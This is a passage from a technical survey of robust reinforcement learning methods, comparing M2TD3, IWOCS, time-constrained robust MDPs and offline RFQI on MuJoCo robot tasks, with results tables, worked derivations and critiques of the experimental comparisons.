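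Tanabe and colleagues tested these parts on InvertedPendulum with a pole mass between 1 and 31. The table gives the mean worst-case return over ten training runs, with its standard error.

| Version | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Five candidates | 822 ± 113 |
| One candidate | 577 ± 129 |
| Ten candidates | 907 ± 89 |
| Five, without the distance rule | 907 ± 88 |
| Five, without the frequency rule | 541 ± 145 |

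Using several candidates and applying the frequency rule both seem to help, but each gain is only about one and a half standard errors, measured on a single task. The distance rule had no visible benefit.

### SoftM2TD3: a step towards domain randomisation

Training against only the worst candidate makes the policy sensitive to mistakes about which candidate is worst. SoftM2TD3 replaces the minimum with a weighted average over all five:

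$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\,J(\theta,\hat\omega_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the recent frequency with which candidate $k$ was the worst. If one candidate has a frequency of 60% and the others have 10% each, the policy trains mostly against the first but still takes some account of the rest. When one frequency is close to 1, the method is almost the same as M2TD3. When all five are equal, as at the start of training, it resembles DR. Tanabe and colleagues expected this objective to be easier to optimise.

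### The 19 tasks

The experiments used the six MuJoCo environments described in the first section, with one, two or three uncertain parameters. The number in a task's name is the number of uncertain parameters. Hopper 2, for example, varies friction and torso mass. The table lists the parameter ranges, with nominal values in brackets. RRLS later reused these ranges.

| Environment | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
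|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1–3 (0.33) | Front left leg mass 0.01–3 (0.04) | Front right leg mass 0.01–3 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah | Friction 0.1–4 (0.4) | Torso mass 0.1–7 (6.36) | Back thigh mass 0.1–3 (1.53) |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1–3 (1.00) | Torso mass 0.1–3 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1–4 (3.93) |
| HumanoidStandup | Torso mass 0.1–16 (8.32) | Right foot mass 0.1–8, or 0.1–5 with three parameters (1.77) | Left thigh mass 0.1–8 (4.53) |
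| InvertedPendulum | Pole mass 1–31 (4.90) | Cart mass 1–11 (9.42) | None |
| Walker | Friction 0.1–4 (0.7) | Torso mass 0.1–5 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1–6 (3.93) |

These sets are wide, and many are lopsided. An Ant leg can weigh up to 75 times its nominal mass, and HalfCheetah's friction can rise to ten times its nominal value but fall only to a quarter of it. In Hopper 2 and Hopper 3, the nominal torso mass lies outside the range. Two more tasks, Small HalfCheetah 1 and Small Hopper 1, have friction ranges of 0.1–3 and 0.1–2.

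Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each task, for 2, 4 or 5 million steps depending on the number of parameters. They then ran 30 episodes at each point of a grid with ten values per parameter, which gives 1,000 environments for three parameters. The worst-case score is the lowest mean return at any grid point, and the average score is the mean over the grid.

The baselines were M3DDPG, DR with TD3, and a version of RARL whose adversary chose physical parameters instead of forces. Because M3DDPG and RARL used the older DDPG algorithm, Tanabe and colleagues also built a DDPG version of their own method, M2-DDPG, for a like-for-like comparison.

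| Task | M2TD3, worst | SoftM2TD3, worst | M3DDPG, worst | RARL, worst | DR, worst | M2TD3, average | DR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 3,840 | 4,080 | 490 | −1,240 | 3,510 | 4,510 | 5,250 |
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 3,920 | −250 | −1,770 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Ant 3 | 100 | 70 | −1,380 | −2,380 | −320 | 2,660 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,240 | −130 | −550 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
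| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 2,820 | −580 | −700 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 5,790 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 930 | 1,530 | −660 | −810 | 1,090 | 3,790 | 5,540 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 598 | 414 | 332 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| Hopper 2 | 533 | 579 | 258 | 334 | 468 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
| Hopper 3 | 284 | 198 | 73 | 164 | 210 | 850 | 1,500 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 93,300 | 94,900 | 80,000 | 52,900 | 96,800 | 108,000 | 112,000 |
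| HumanoidStandup 2 | 65,000 | 79,400 | 63,700 | 57,800 | 73,100 | 97,000 | 106,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 62,000 | 59,900 | 60,100 | 55,400 | 54,100 | 109,000 | 104,000 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 653 | 109 | 153 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 356 | 136 | 2 | 2 | 57 | 613 | 918 |
| Walker 1 | 2,830 | 3,020 | 890 | 90 | 2,190 | 3,700 | 3,590 |
| Walker 2 | 3,140 | 2,640 | 390 | 60 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
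| Walker 3 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 280 | 0 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 4,480 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 5,070 | 1,260 | −520 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 2,230 | 1,390 | 510 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than DR on 13 of the 19 tasks. The gap was more than two standard errors on seven of them: all three Ant tasks, HalfCheetah 2, Hopper 2 and both InvertedPendulum tasks. DR had a higher worst-case score on the other six tasks, but by more than two standard errors only on Small HalfCheetah 1. DR had the higher average score on 13 tasks, and M2TD3 on six.

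The trade-off between average and worst-case performance varied widely by task. On InvertedPendulum 1, M2TD3 had a much better worst case than DR and a slightly better average. On HalfCheetah 1, its average return was about 2,000 points lower than DR's, and its worst case was no better. Both methods were far more robust there than ordinary TD3 trained in the nominal environment, which scored 10,200 in that environment but −340 at the worst friction.

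SoftM2TD3 had better worst-case performance than M2TD3 on nine tasks and better average performance on nine. Its worst-case performance beat DR's on 15 tasks, two more than M2TD3's did, but many of the differences are small.

M2TD3's large margins over RARL and M3DDPG come partly from its better base algorithm. M2-DDPG, the same method built on DDPG, beat DR's worst-case score on only seven tasks. It still beat RARL on every task and M3DDPG on 17, and these wins are better evidence for the method itself than M2TD3's margins. Tanabe and colleagues attribute M3DDPG's low scores to its assumption that the environment can change at every step. RARL's scores are weak evidence of how a well-trained adversary would perform, because its worst case was below that of ordinary TD3 on 16 tasks.

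### Small uncertainty sets

DR had a better worst-case score than M2TD3 on the two tasks with narrower friction ranges, which Tanabe and colleagues present as a limitation of M2TD3. When returns vary little across the set, raising the average also raises the minimum, and M2TD3 may end up with a suboptimal policy because its max-min problem is harder to solve.

The scores support this explanation. On both tasks, DR's return in its worst environment was higher than M2TD3's average over all environments. DR's policy was therefore better even by worst-case return, which M2TD3 is trained to maximise. M2TD3's training failed to find a policy that good, rather than trading average return for robustness.

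On Hopper, the worst-case score also depends strongly on where the parameter range ends. Lowering the maximum friction from 3 to 2 raised DR's score from 528 to 3,420 and M2TD3's from 621 to 2,880. A designer who is confident that friction will never exceed 2 would have reason to choose DR here.

### When the critic hides the worst case

M2TD3 chooses the worst candidate from the critic's predictions, without running the policy in each environment to check. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen parameters may differ from the actual worst ones because the critic is not fully trained, the search is incomplete, or the predictions do not match the returns.

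The critic's overestimates can be harder to correct than its underestimates. Suppose a robot's true return is 200 at low friction and 500 at high friction. If the critic wrongly predicts 100 at high friction, the search selects high friction, the program runs more episodes there, and the new data can correct the prediction. If the critic instead predicts 600 at low friction, the search also selects high friction. The program then runs few episodes at low friction, so the error can persist while the policy continues to fail there.

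TD3's lower-of-two rule reduces the risk of predictions that are too high, but *WD3* (2020) reports that the resulting predictions tend to be too low. This could change which environment looks worst, but only if the size of the underestimate varies between environments.

Random replacement gives the program another chance to find a hidden worst case. A new candidate starts with a frequency of one fifth, so the program may soon run an episode near it. But if the critic never ranks it worst, its frequency falls below 5% after about three episodes, and the program may discard it without trying it.

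The average $J$ can mislead the search even if every prediction is correct, because it uses states from all the sampled environments. A robot that falls after 20 steps adds 20 states to the buffer, while one that walks for 1,000 steps adds 1,000, so most of the states may come from successful walks. A floor on which the robot usually falls at the start could then have an acceptable $J$ if the robot would handle it once already walking.

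Tanabe and colleagues checked the search on HalfCheetah 1 by running the policy at ten friction values every 100,000 steps. The worst value shifted among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. M2TD3's candidates were near 0.1 and 4.0 early on and near 0.5 in the middle, so the search roughly followed these changes. This is encouraging, but friction is the only parameter searched in this task, and searching over one parameter is much easier than searching over three.

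The final scores come from real episodes in the simulator, so critic error cannot inflate them. The grid can still miss a bad environment between its points, which are more than 0.4 apart for HalfCheetah's friction.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson avoided a critic that takes the parameters as input, citing the risk of errors when it generalises. Their method, IWOCS, searches for the worst parameters by running episodes. On 11 of these tasks, they report an average worst-case gain over ordinary TD3 about twice as large as M2TD3's, although IWOCS did worse on Ant. IWOCS also uses a different base algorithm and a different kind of policy, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from errors in M2TD3's critic.

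## IWOCS and time-constrained robust MDPs: fixed and changing environments

Friction and body mass affect a robot's motion in every state, so the uncertainty sets in the MuJoCo tasks are not rectangular. Training against an adversary that changes these parameters at every step can make a policy needlessly cautious. Two approaches from 2024 restrict the adversary. IWOCS searches for the worst fixed environment, while time-constrained robust MDPs let the environment change only slowly.

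### Why fixed environments are still hard

Fixing the environment makes the model more realistic, but not easier to solve. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set contains only two environments. In the proof, the planner assigns each loss in a list to one of the two environments. With losses of 3, 5 and 8, the planner can put 3 and 5 in one environment and 8 in the other, for a worst-case loss of 8. The best policy therefore splits the list into two groups with totals as equal as possible, and no known method does this efficiently for every list. A second construction extends the result to policies that choose at random.

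Gradient methods can also stop at a poor local minimum. In another of Li's examples, the lowest worst-case cost that the planner can reach is $\min(p,\,1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking a certain first action. The cost is 0 at $p=0$, rises to 1/3 at $p=1/3$, and falls to $-1$ at $p=1$. Gradient descent that starts with $p$ below 1/3 ends at $p=0$ and misses the much better policy at $p=1$.

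*Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) still lets an adversary change the unknown parameters of a simulated vehicle at every step, while acknowledging that this is conservative. Treating the parameters as fixed but unknown would make the problem partially observable and much harder to solve.

### How IWOCS works

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson break the problem into a series of ordinary RL problems. Their method, incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), repeats these steps:

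1. The program trains a policy and a critic in a single environment, without any adversary.
2. It combines the critics trained so far by taking the lowest prediction for each action, $Q_i(s,a)=\min_{j\le i}Q_j(s,a)$. The combined policy takes the action for which $Q_i$ is highest.
3. It searches the whole uncertainty set for the environment in which the combined policy has the lowest return.
4. If this return matches the prediction of $Q_i$ at the start of the episode, within a set tolerance, the program stops. Otherwise, it trains a new policy and critic in that environment, adds them to the collection and goes back to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

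This stopping rule makes sense because each critic predicts the best return possible in its own environment, so the highest combined prediction at the start is an upper limit on the worst-case return of any deterministic policy. If the critics are exact and the combined policy reaches this limit, no deterministic policy can do better.

However, the program may never reach that point. Adding a critic can only lower the combined predictions, and they cannot fall below the robust value, so they must converge, but possibly to a value that is too high. Suppose a robot can stay at its base for a guaranteed reward of 6 or go to a junction. In one environment, turning left at the junction earns 10 and turning right earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A robot that knows its environment can always earn 10 at the junction, so both critics value the trip at 10. The combined policy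 therefore leaves the base and earns nothing in one of the two environments. Further rounds do not correct the mistake because both environments are already in the collection.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson first tried IWOCS on a small grid with three corridors, in which wind blew the agent back with probability $\alpha$, $\alpha^3$ or $\alpha^6$. The uncertainty set contained 25 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5. IWOCS found the worst-case $\alpha$ after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

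### The version for simulated robots

The deep version of IWOCS trains each policy with SAC. In each state, it follows the policy whose critic predicts the lowest return. This differs from step 2 because it may never consider an action that is safe in every environment but best in none. It also ignores a policy in states unlike those the policy was trained on, which it recognises by checking how well a learned model predicted the latest movement. If no policy qualifies, the robot follows a default policy trained with domain randomisation (DR).

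IWOCS searches for the worst environment with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In each of six generations, CMA-ES draws 100 candidate environments from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the policy in each, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards those with the lowest returns. It needs no gradient and can escape some local minima. The variant IWOCS* tries every point on a grid instead.

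The comparison covers 11 of the tasks from the M2TD3 experiments, with ten seeds each. Every method had 4 million training steps for two uncertain parameters and 5 million for three. IWOCS divided these steps between the default policy and three or four later ones, each trained for 800,000 steps. Training used all of them, so the episodes run during the search were extra. A single search could take 6,000 episodes, because the program repeated the 600 trials for ten settings of the rule that decides when a policy qualifies. IWOCS took 36 to 48 hours, about twice as long as SAC alone.

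The table gives worst-case scores, normalised so that ordinary TD3, trained in the nominal environment, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on every task. The scores for methods other than IWOCS come from Tanabe and colleagues' paper.

| Task | SoftM2TD3 | M3DDPG | RARL | DR | IWOCS | IWOCS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 0.92 | −0.72 | −1.32 | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Ant 3 | 0.97 | −0.36 | −1.28 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
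| HalfCheetah 2 | 1.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 1.39 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Hopper 2 | 1.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 6.34 | 6.52 |
| Hopper 3 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 4.64 | 4.94 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
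| Walker 2 | 0.83 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Walker 3 | 1.03 | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 2.10 | 2.33 |
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.88 | 2.04 |

IWOCS* had the best score on seven tasks, and IWOCS beat all the older methods on six. The means depend heavily on the two Hopper tasks, without which they fall to 1.22 for IWOCS* and 1.08 for IWOCS, only slightly above M2TD3. Both versions did badly on Ant. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson suggest that a nearly weightless Ant moves so chaotically that the data from it mislead training.

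### Where the gains come from

The records of individual runs let us separate the search from the default policy. The table gives raw worst-case returns for the two-parameter tasks except InvertedPendulum.

| Task | M2TD3 | Default policy, before the search | IWOCS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 500 | 2,270 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 1,570 | 3,020 |
| Hopper 2 | 533 | 3,350 | 3,358 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 65,000 | 56,700 | 66,200 |
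| Walker 2 | 3,140 | 3,770 | 4,100 |

The search helped a lot on Ant and HalfCheetah. On Hopper 2, where IWOCS* had its largest advantage over M2TD3, the search added almost nothing because the default policy already had nearly all of that advantage. The default policy also had the same worst environment and the same score in all ten runs of each task. This suggests that the runs shared one default policy. If so, the ten seeds provide little evidence of how reliably its training works.

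The choice of SAC may matter too. SAC trained only in the nominal environment had a worst-case score of 1,400 on Hopper 2, well above M2TD3's score. The comparison did not include M2TD3 combined with SAC.

The test grids may also have differed. The worst environments recorded for IWOCS* lie on a grid that seems to stop one step below the top of each range. On HalfCheetah 2, for example, the worst friction was 3.61 in every run, although the range extends to 4, a value that Tanabe and colleagues tested. On Hopper, M2TD3 scored far higher when the maximum friction was lower, so leaving out the highest values could explain part of the gap.

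On HumanoidStandup 2, the loop ended too early in four of the ten runs because the search chose the same worst environment twice. The policy trained in that environment scored at least 138,000 there, but the combined policy scored 56,700, the same as the default policy.

### Limiting how fast the environment changes

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, allow the parameters $\omega$ to change during an episode, but by no more than a distance $L$ at each step:

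$$\lVert\omega_{t+1}-\omega_t\rVert\le L.$$

With $L=0$, the uncertainty is static, and with a very large $L$, the adversary can move anywhere in the set at every step. Training uses $L=0.001$, with each parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A parameter can then cross its whole range in an episode of 1,000 steps, but only if it moves in the same direction throughout. In HalfCheetah, friction can change by at most 0.0039 per step.

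If the policy observes $\omega$, the pair $(s,\omega)$ acts as the state of an ordinary game. The adversary chooses a small change $b$, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,\omega)=\max_a\ \min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s',\omega+b)\big],$$

where $s'$ follows the dynamics of $\omega+b$. The update is a contraction, and the proof does not need rectangularity. If the policy cannot observe $\omega$, the game is partially observable, and there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

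For that case, Zouitine and colleagues prove a weaker result that limits how much the worst-case return can change over time. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only the dynamics change, the limit per step is $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $L_P$ is the largest total change in the next-state probabilities. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_P=0.001$, this is 9.9 per step. The return is at most 100, so after 11 steps the limit is larger than any possible change.

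The method has three variants. Vanilla TC policies observe only the current state. Stacked-TC policies also observe the previous state and action, which may reveal something about the parameters. Oracle-TC policies observe the parameters themselves, which a real robot often cannot measure. Each variant can train with an adversary based on RARL or M2TD3. Besides adding the step limit, the M2TD3 version replaces the original's five candidates for the worst parameters with an adversary network.

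### Scores under drift and in fixed environments

The experiments used five MuJoCo tasks with three uncertain parameters, 5 million training steps and ten seeds. Zouitine and colleagues tested each finished policy under drift by training a new adversary against it for another 5 million steps, with $L=0.001$. For fixed environments, they used a grid of 1,000 points. The table gives means over the five tasks, normalised as before.

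| Method | Policy observes | Drift, against the adversary | Fixed, worst case | Fixed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | State | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | State | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TC-RARL | State | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Stacked-TC-RARL | State and last step | 1.78 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| Oracle-TC-RARL | State and parameters | 2.54 | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| M2TD3 | State | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
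| TC-M2TD3 | State | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | State and last step | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | State and parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Oracle M2TD3, no step limit | State and parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |

TC-M2TD3 did much better than M2TD3 under drift and about equally well overall in the worst fixed environment, though the worst-case results differed widely between tasks. On Ant, TC-M2TD3's worst-case return was −271 against 2,323 for M2TD3, while on HalfCheetah it was 3,287 against 2,032. Stacked-TC-M2TD3, which observes the last step, had a lower mean score under drift than TC-M2TD3 (2.10 against 2.90), but only because of HumanoidStandup. Over the other four tasks, it did better.

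The scores under drift are very close to the average scores in fixed environments. TC-M2TD3's raw returns show the same pattern.

| Task | Drift, against the adversary | Fixed, worst case | Fixed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,181 | −271 | 7,367 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,516 | 3,287 | 8,468 |
| Hopper | 2,511 | 333 | 2,756 |
| HumanoidStandup | 129,183 | 73,428 | 130,305 |
| Walker | 4,964 | 2,604 | 5,071 |

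In this test, the adversary did far less harm than the worst fixed environment, probably because each episode started from parameters it had not chosen and it could move away from them only slowly. An adversary that could choose the starting parameters would do at least as much harm as the worst fixed environment. The test therefore measures how well a policy copes with drift from a typical starting point, and a high score does not rule out failure in the worst environment.

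Zouitine and colleagues also tested drift that did not respond to the robot. In one test, the parameters moved in a straight line from a random starting point to a corner of the set over 1,000 steps. TC-M2TD3 beat DR on four of the five tasks, for example by 6,451 to 5,290 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, ordinary TD3 scored 1,722 and M2TD3 scored 970, so protection against the worst case lowered performance there.

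These scores can't be compared with those in the IWOCS paper, even though M2TD3 scores 1 in both. On Ant with three parameters, M2TD3's worst-case return was 100 in Tanabe and colleagues' results, which the IWOCS paper uses, but 2,323 here. Both papers report the same parameter ranges and number of training steps.

### Wear, payloads and wind

A static model suits a robot that picks up its load before it starts walking. If the robot picks up a parcel on the way, its mass jumps by more than a limit of 0.001 per step allows. A step-by-step adversary covers the jump, but also allows the mass to keep changing afterwards. The sets discussed earlier that allow only a fixed number of deviations would describe this case better.

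Zouitine and colleagues give wear as an example of slow change, such as a pendulum rod that gradually stretches or loses mass. But wear is usually negligible within one episode, so a static method such as IWOCS or M2TD3 is suitable. A time-constrained model is more useful for a machine that runs for months without a break. Sensors can also drift, and *TCRL* (2026) applies a similar limit to corrupted observations. Each disturbance must stay close to the previous one, but the permitted change can grow over time, so the adversary can build up a persistent error.

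The right model for wind depends on how quickly the wind changes. A steady breeze is a fixed condition, a slowly turning wind fits a time-constrained model, and sudden gusts need a much larger $L$ or a fully dynamic adversary. Wind also does not react to the robot. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this point about a drone and argues that planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. It proposes choosing, among the policies with the best worst-case return, one that no other policy dominates. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The drone then keeps its worst-case guarantee without needlessly giving up return in milder wind.

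## RFQI and related methods: robust training without access to the shifted environments

Domain randomisation (DR), M2TD3 and IWOCS all need a simulator whose friction and masses the training program can change. Such a simulator is not always available. For example, a factory may have only logs from a robot that worked on a dry floor, but its engineers may still want a policy that copes with a wet one.

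*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which trains a policy on a fixed dataset of transitions from the nominal environment. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular and contains, for each state and action, every next-state distribution within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. The algorithm has no data from the rest of the set and is not given the nominal probabilities, so it cannot search for the worst distribution directly, the way robust dynamic programming does.

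### Replacing the adversary with a cap

RFQI uses a dual form to turn the minimum over distributions into a maximum over a single number $\eta$. This maximum involves only averages under the nominal distribution $q$, which RFQI can estimate from its data.

Under a total-variation limit, the adversary moves probability $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one. Suppose the planner caps all values at $\eta$, so that a state worth more than $\eta$ counts as $\eta$. Capping can only lower an average. The capped values lie between $v_{\min}$, the value of the worst state, and $\eta$, so moving probability $\rho$ lowers their average by at most $\rho(\eta-v_{\min})$. For every distribution $p$ in the set, therefore,

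$$\mathbb{E}_p[V]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[\min(V,\eta)]-\rho(\eta-v_{\min}).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $p$, so it is a lower limit on the worst case. It is exact when $\eta$ is set so that the adversary takes all its probability from states worth at least $\eta$ and leaves none on states worth more. The worst case is therefore

$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\min(V,\eta)]-\rho(\eta-v_{\min})\Big\}.$$

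In the earlier planning example, the risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, and the adversary can move 0.2 of probability. A cap $\eta$ between 0 and 10 gives $0.9\eta-0.2\eta=0.7\eta$, which is highest at $\eta=10$, where it equals 7. Above 10, the capped average stays at 9 while the subtracted term keeps growing. The maximum matches the direct calculation, $0.7\times10$, but a program can estimate this version from samples. If nine of ten recorded transitions reached the good state, the average value with a cap of 10 is 9, and the estimate is $9-2=7$.

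The formula still requires $v_{\min}$, and the worst state may not appear in the data. Panaganti and colleagues assume a fail state, which gives no reward and cannot be left, such as that of a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. If rewards are never negative, $v_{\min}$ is then 0. The assumption also means that the adversary can make the robot collapse with probability $\rho$ at any step, however stable its position.

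Sets based on the KL distance have a similar dual, which Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use with a limit of $\epsilon$:

$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ controls how much weight the low values receive. In the example, a KL limit of 0.154 allows the same shift of 0.2. The best $\eta$ is about 0.135, and the worst case is again 7.

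### The algorithm

The best cap depends on the state and action, and a large problem has too many state-action pairs to search for each cap separately. RFQI therefore trains a network, $g(s,a)$, to output the cap, alongside the critic $Q(s,a)$.

1. The program starts with $Q=0$ everywhere.
2. For each transition, it calculates the value of the next state, $V'=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. It trains $g$ to maximise the average of $\min(V',g(s,a))-\rho\,g(s,a)$ over the dataset.
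3. It fits a new critic by least squares to the targets $r+\gamma\big[\min(V',g(s,a))-\rho\,g(s,a)\big]$.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds. The final policy takes the action with the highest $Q$.

With a cap of 10 in the example, the bracket in step 3 equals 8 for a transition to the good state and −2 for a transition to the bad one. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is the worst-case value of 7, and least squares fits the critic to this average.

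The version of RFQI for simulated robots builds on batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to those in the dataset. Without this restriction, the policy might choose an action unlike any in the dataset because the critic wrongly predicts a high return for it.

### What RFQI achieved

Panaganti and colleagues compared RFQI with ordinary fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which uses the same data but has no adversary. They used 100,000 transitions for a cart-and-pole task and a million each for Hopper and HalfCheetah. They then changed one property of the simulated robot at a time. The table gives the approximate returns they highlight from their curves.

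| Task | Change | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper | Joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

On the cart-and-pole task, RFQI's return was 75% higher than FQI's when each action had a 40% chance of being disturbed. But the two methods performed similarly when Panaganti and colleagues changed Hopper's motor range or thigh-joint stiffness, or HalfCheetah's joint damping or joint friction. They suggest that the data were not representative with respect to these properties.

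The researchers tried values of $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.6 and found 0.5 best for the cart and Hopper and 0.3 best for HalfCheetah. An engineer with only nominal data could not choose $\rho$ by testing policies in shifted environments. One of the Hopper datasets came from a policy trained with its motors limited to 85% of their normal range. FQI used the same data, so the comparison is fair, but this dataset may be more varied than a typical log.

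The theory behind RFQI does not cover these tests. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Stiffening a joint changes that next state, if only slightly. The total-variation distance between two different deterministic outcomes is 1, the maximum, however close the two states are, so an uncertainty set with $\rho=0.5$ excludes the robot with the stiffer joint.

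Deterministic transitions also simplify the dual. When only one next state is possible, the best cap is that state's value, and the target becomes $r+\gamma(1-\rho)V'$, which is the ordinary FQI target with a lower discount factor (0.495 instead of 0.99 when $\rho=0.5$). The trained networks only approximate this target, and BCQ keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. Still, some of RFQI's advantage may come from giving less weight to distant rewards. Running FQI with the lower discount factor would test this.

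### How much data robust learning needs

Panaganti and colleagues prove a limit on how far RFQI's worst-case return can fall below the best possible one. With enough rounds and sufficiently flexible networks, the shortfall is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, no more than about

$$\frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ count the functions that the critic and the cap network can represent. Halving the limit takes four times as much data.

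The constant $C$ measures how well the dataset covers the states and actions that any policy might reach in the nominal environment. If some policy would visit a state and action 100 times as often as they appear in the data, $C$ is at least 10,000. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to $C$, so even a very long log of one cautious policy may be of little use.

The comparable result for ordinary offline learning lacks the factor $1/\rho$ and the term for the cap network. To reach the same accuracy, RFQI's guarantee requires about $1/\rho^2$ times as much data, or 4 times as much at $\rho=0.5$ and 100 times at $\rho=0.1$. The requirement grows as the uncertainty set shrinks, which is odd because robust learning becomes ordinary learning as $\rho$ approaches 0. The factor probably comes from the proof, which allows caps up to $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$, although a cap above the highest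 possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is never useful. Panaganti and colleagues leave open the minimum amount of data that any method would need.

Shi and colleagues, in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024), found that how much data robust learning needs relative to ordinary learning depends on the distance that defines the uncertainty set. Rare outcomes may explain why. Suppose an action causes an accident with probability 0.0001. A chi-squared limit of 1 lets the adversary raise this to about 0.01. A sample of 1,000 transitions would probably contain no accident, and a chi-squared set built from those data would then rule accidents out. Under a total-variation limit of $\rho$ with a known fail state, the adversary can add $\rho$ to the probability of failure whether or not the data contain an accident, so missing the rare event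 hardly changes the worst-case estimate.

### Robustness as a penalty

A program can also avoid searching for a worst case by subtracting a penalty from the nominal return, which is called regularisation. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) showed in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that regularisation can be equivalent to optimising for the worst case.

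The simplest case is uncertainty about rewards. Suppose an adversary can change the rewards of the actions in a state by any amounts whose Euclidean length is at most $\alpha$. The worst such change lowers the expected reward of a policy with action probabilities $\pi$ by $\alpha\lVert\pi\rVert$, where $\lVert\pi\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Uncertainty about rewards therefore favours policies that spread their choices across actions. A policy that always takes the same action loses $\alpha$, while one that chooses equally between two actions loses about $0.71\alpha$.

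If the adversary changes the transition probabilities instead, the loss also depends on the values of the next states. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a penalty that depends on both the policy and the values, which explains the title. The table gives the penalty for four sets.

| What the adversary can change | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Rewards in a state, by a Euclidean length of $\alpha$ | $\alpha\lVert\pi\rVert$ |
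| Transition probabilities in a state, by a Euclidean length of $\beta$ | $\gamma\beta\lVert\pi\rVert\lVert V\rVert$ |
| Next-state distribution, within a chi-squared limit of $t$ | $\gamma\sqrt t\,\times$ standard deviation of the next state's value |
| Next-state distribution, within a total-variation limit of $\rho$, in a deterministic environment with a fail state | $\gamma\rho V'$ |

The formula in the second row does not require probabilities to be non-negative and sum to 1. The third row gives Iyengar's chi-squared formula, under the same condition as before. Each penalty takes little computation, and *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* presents this as a way to develop learning methods that have robustness guarantees but need less computation.

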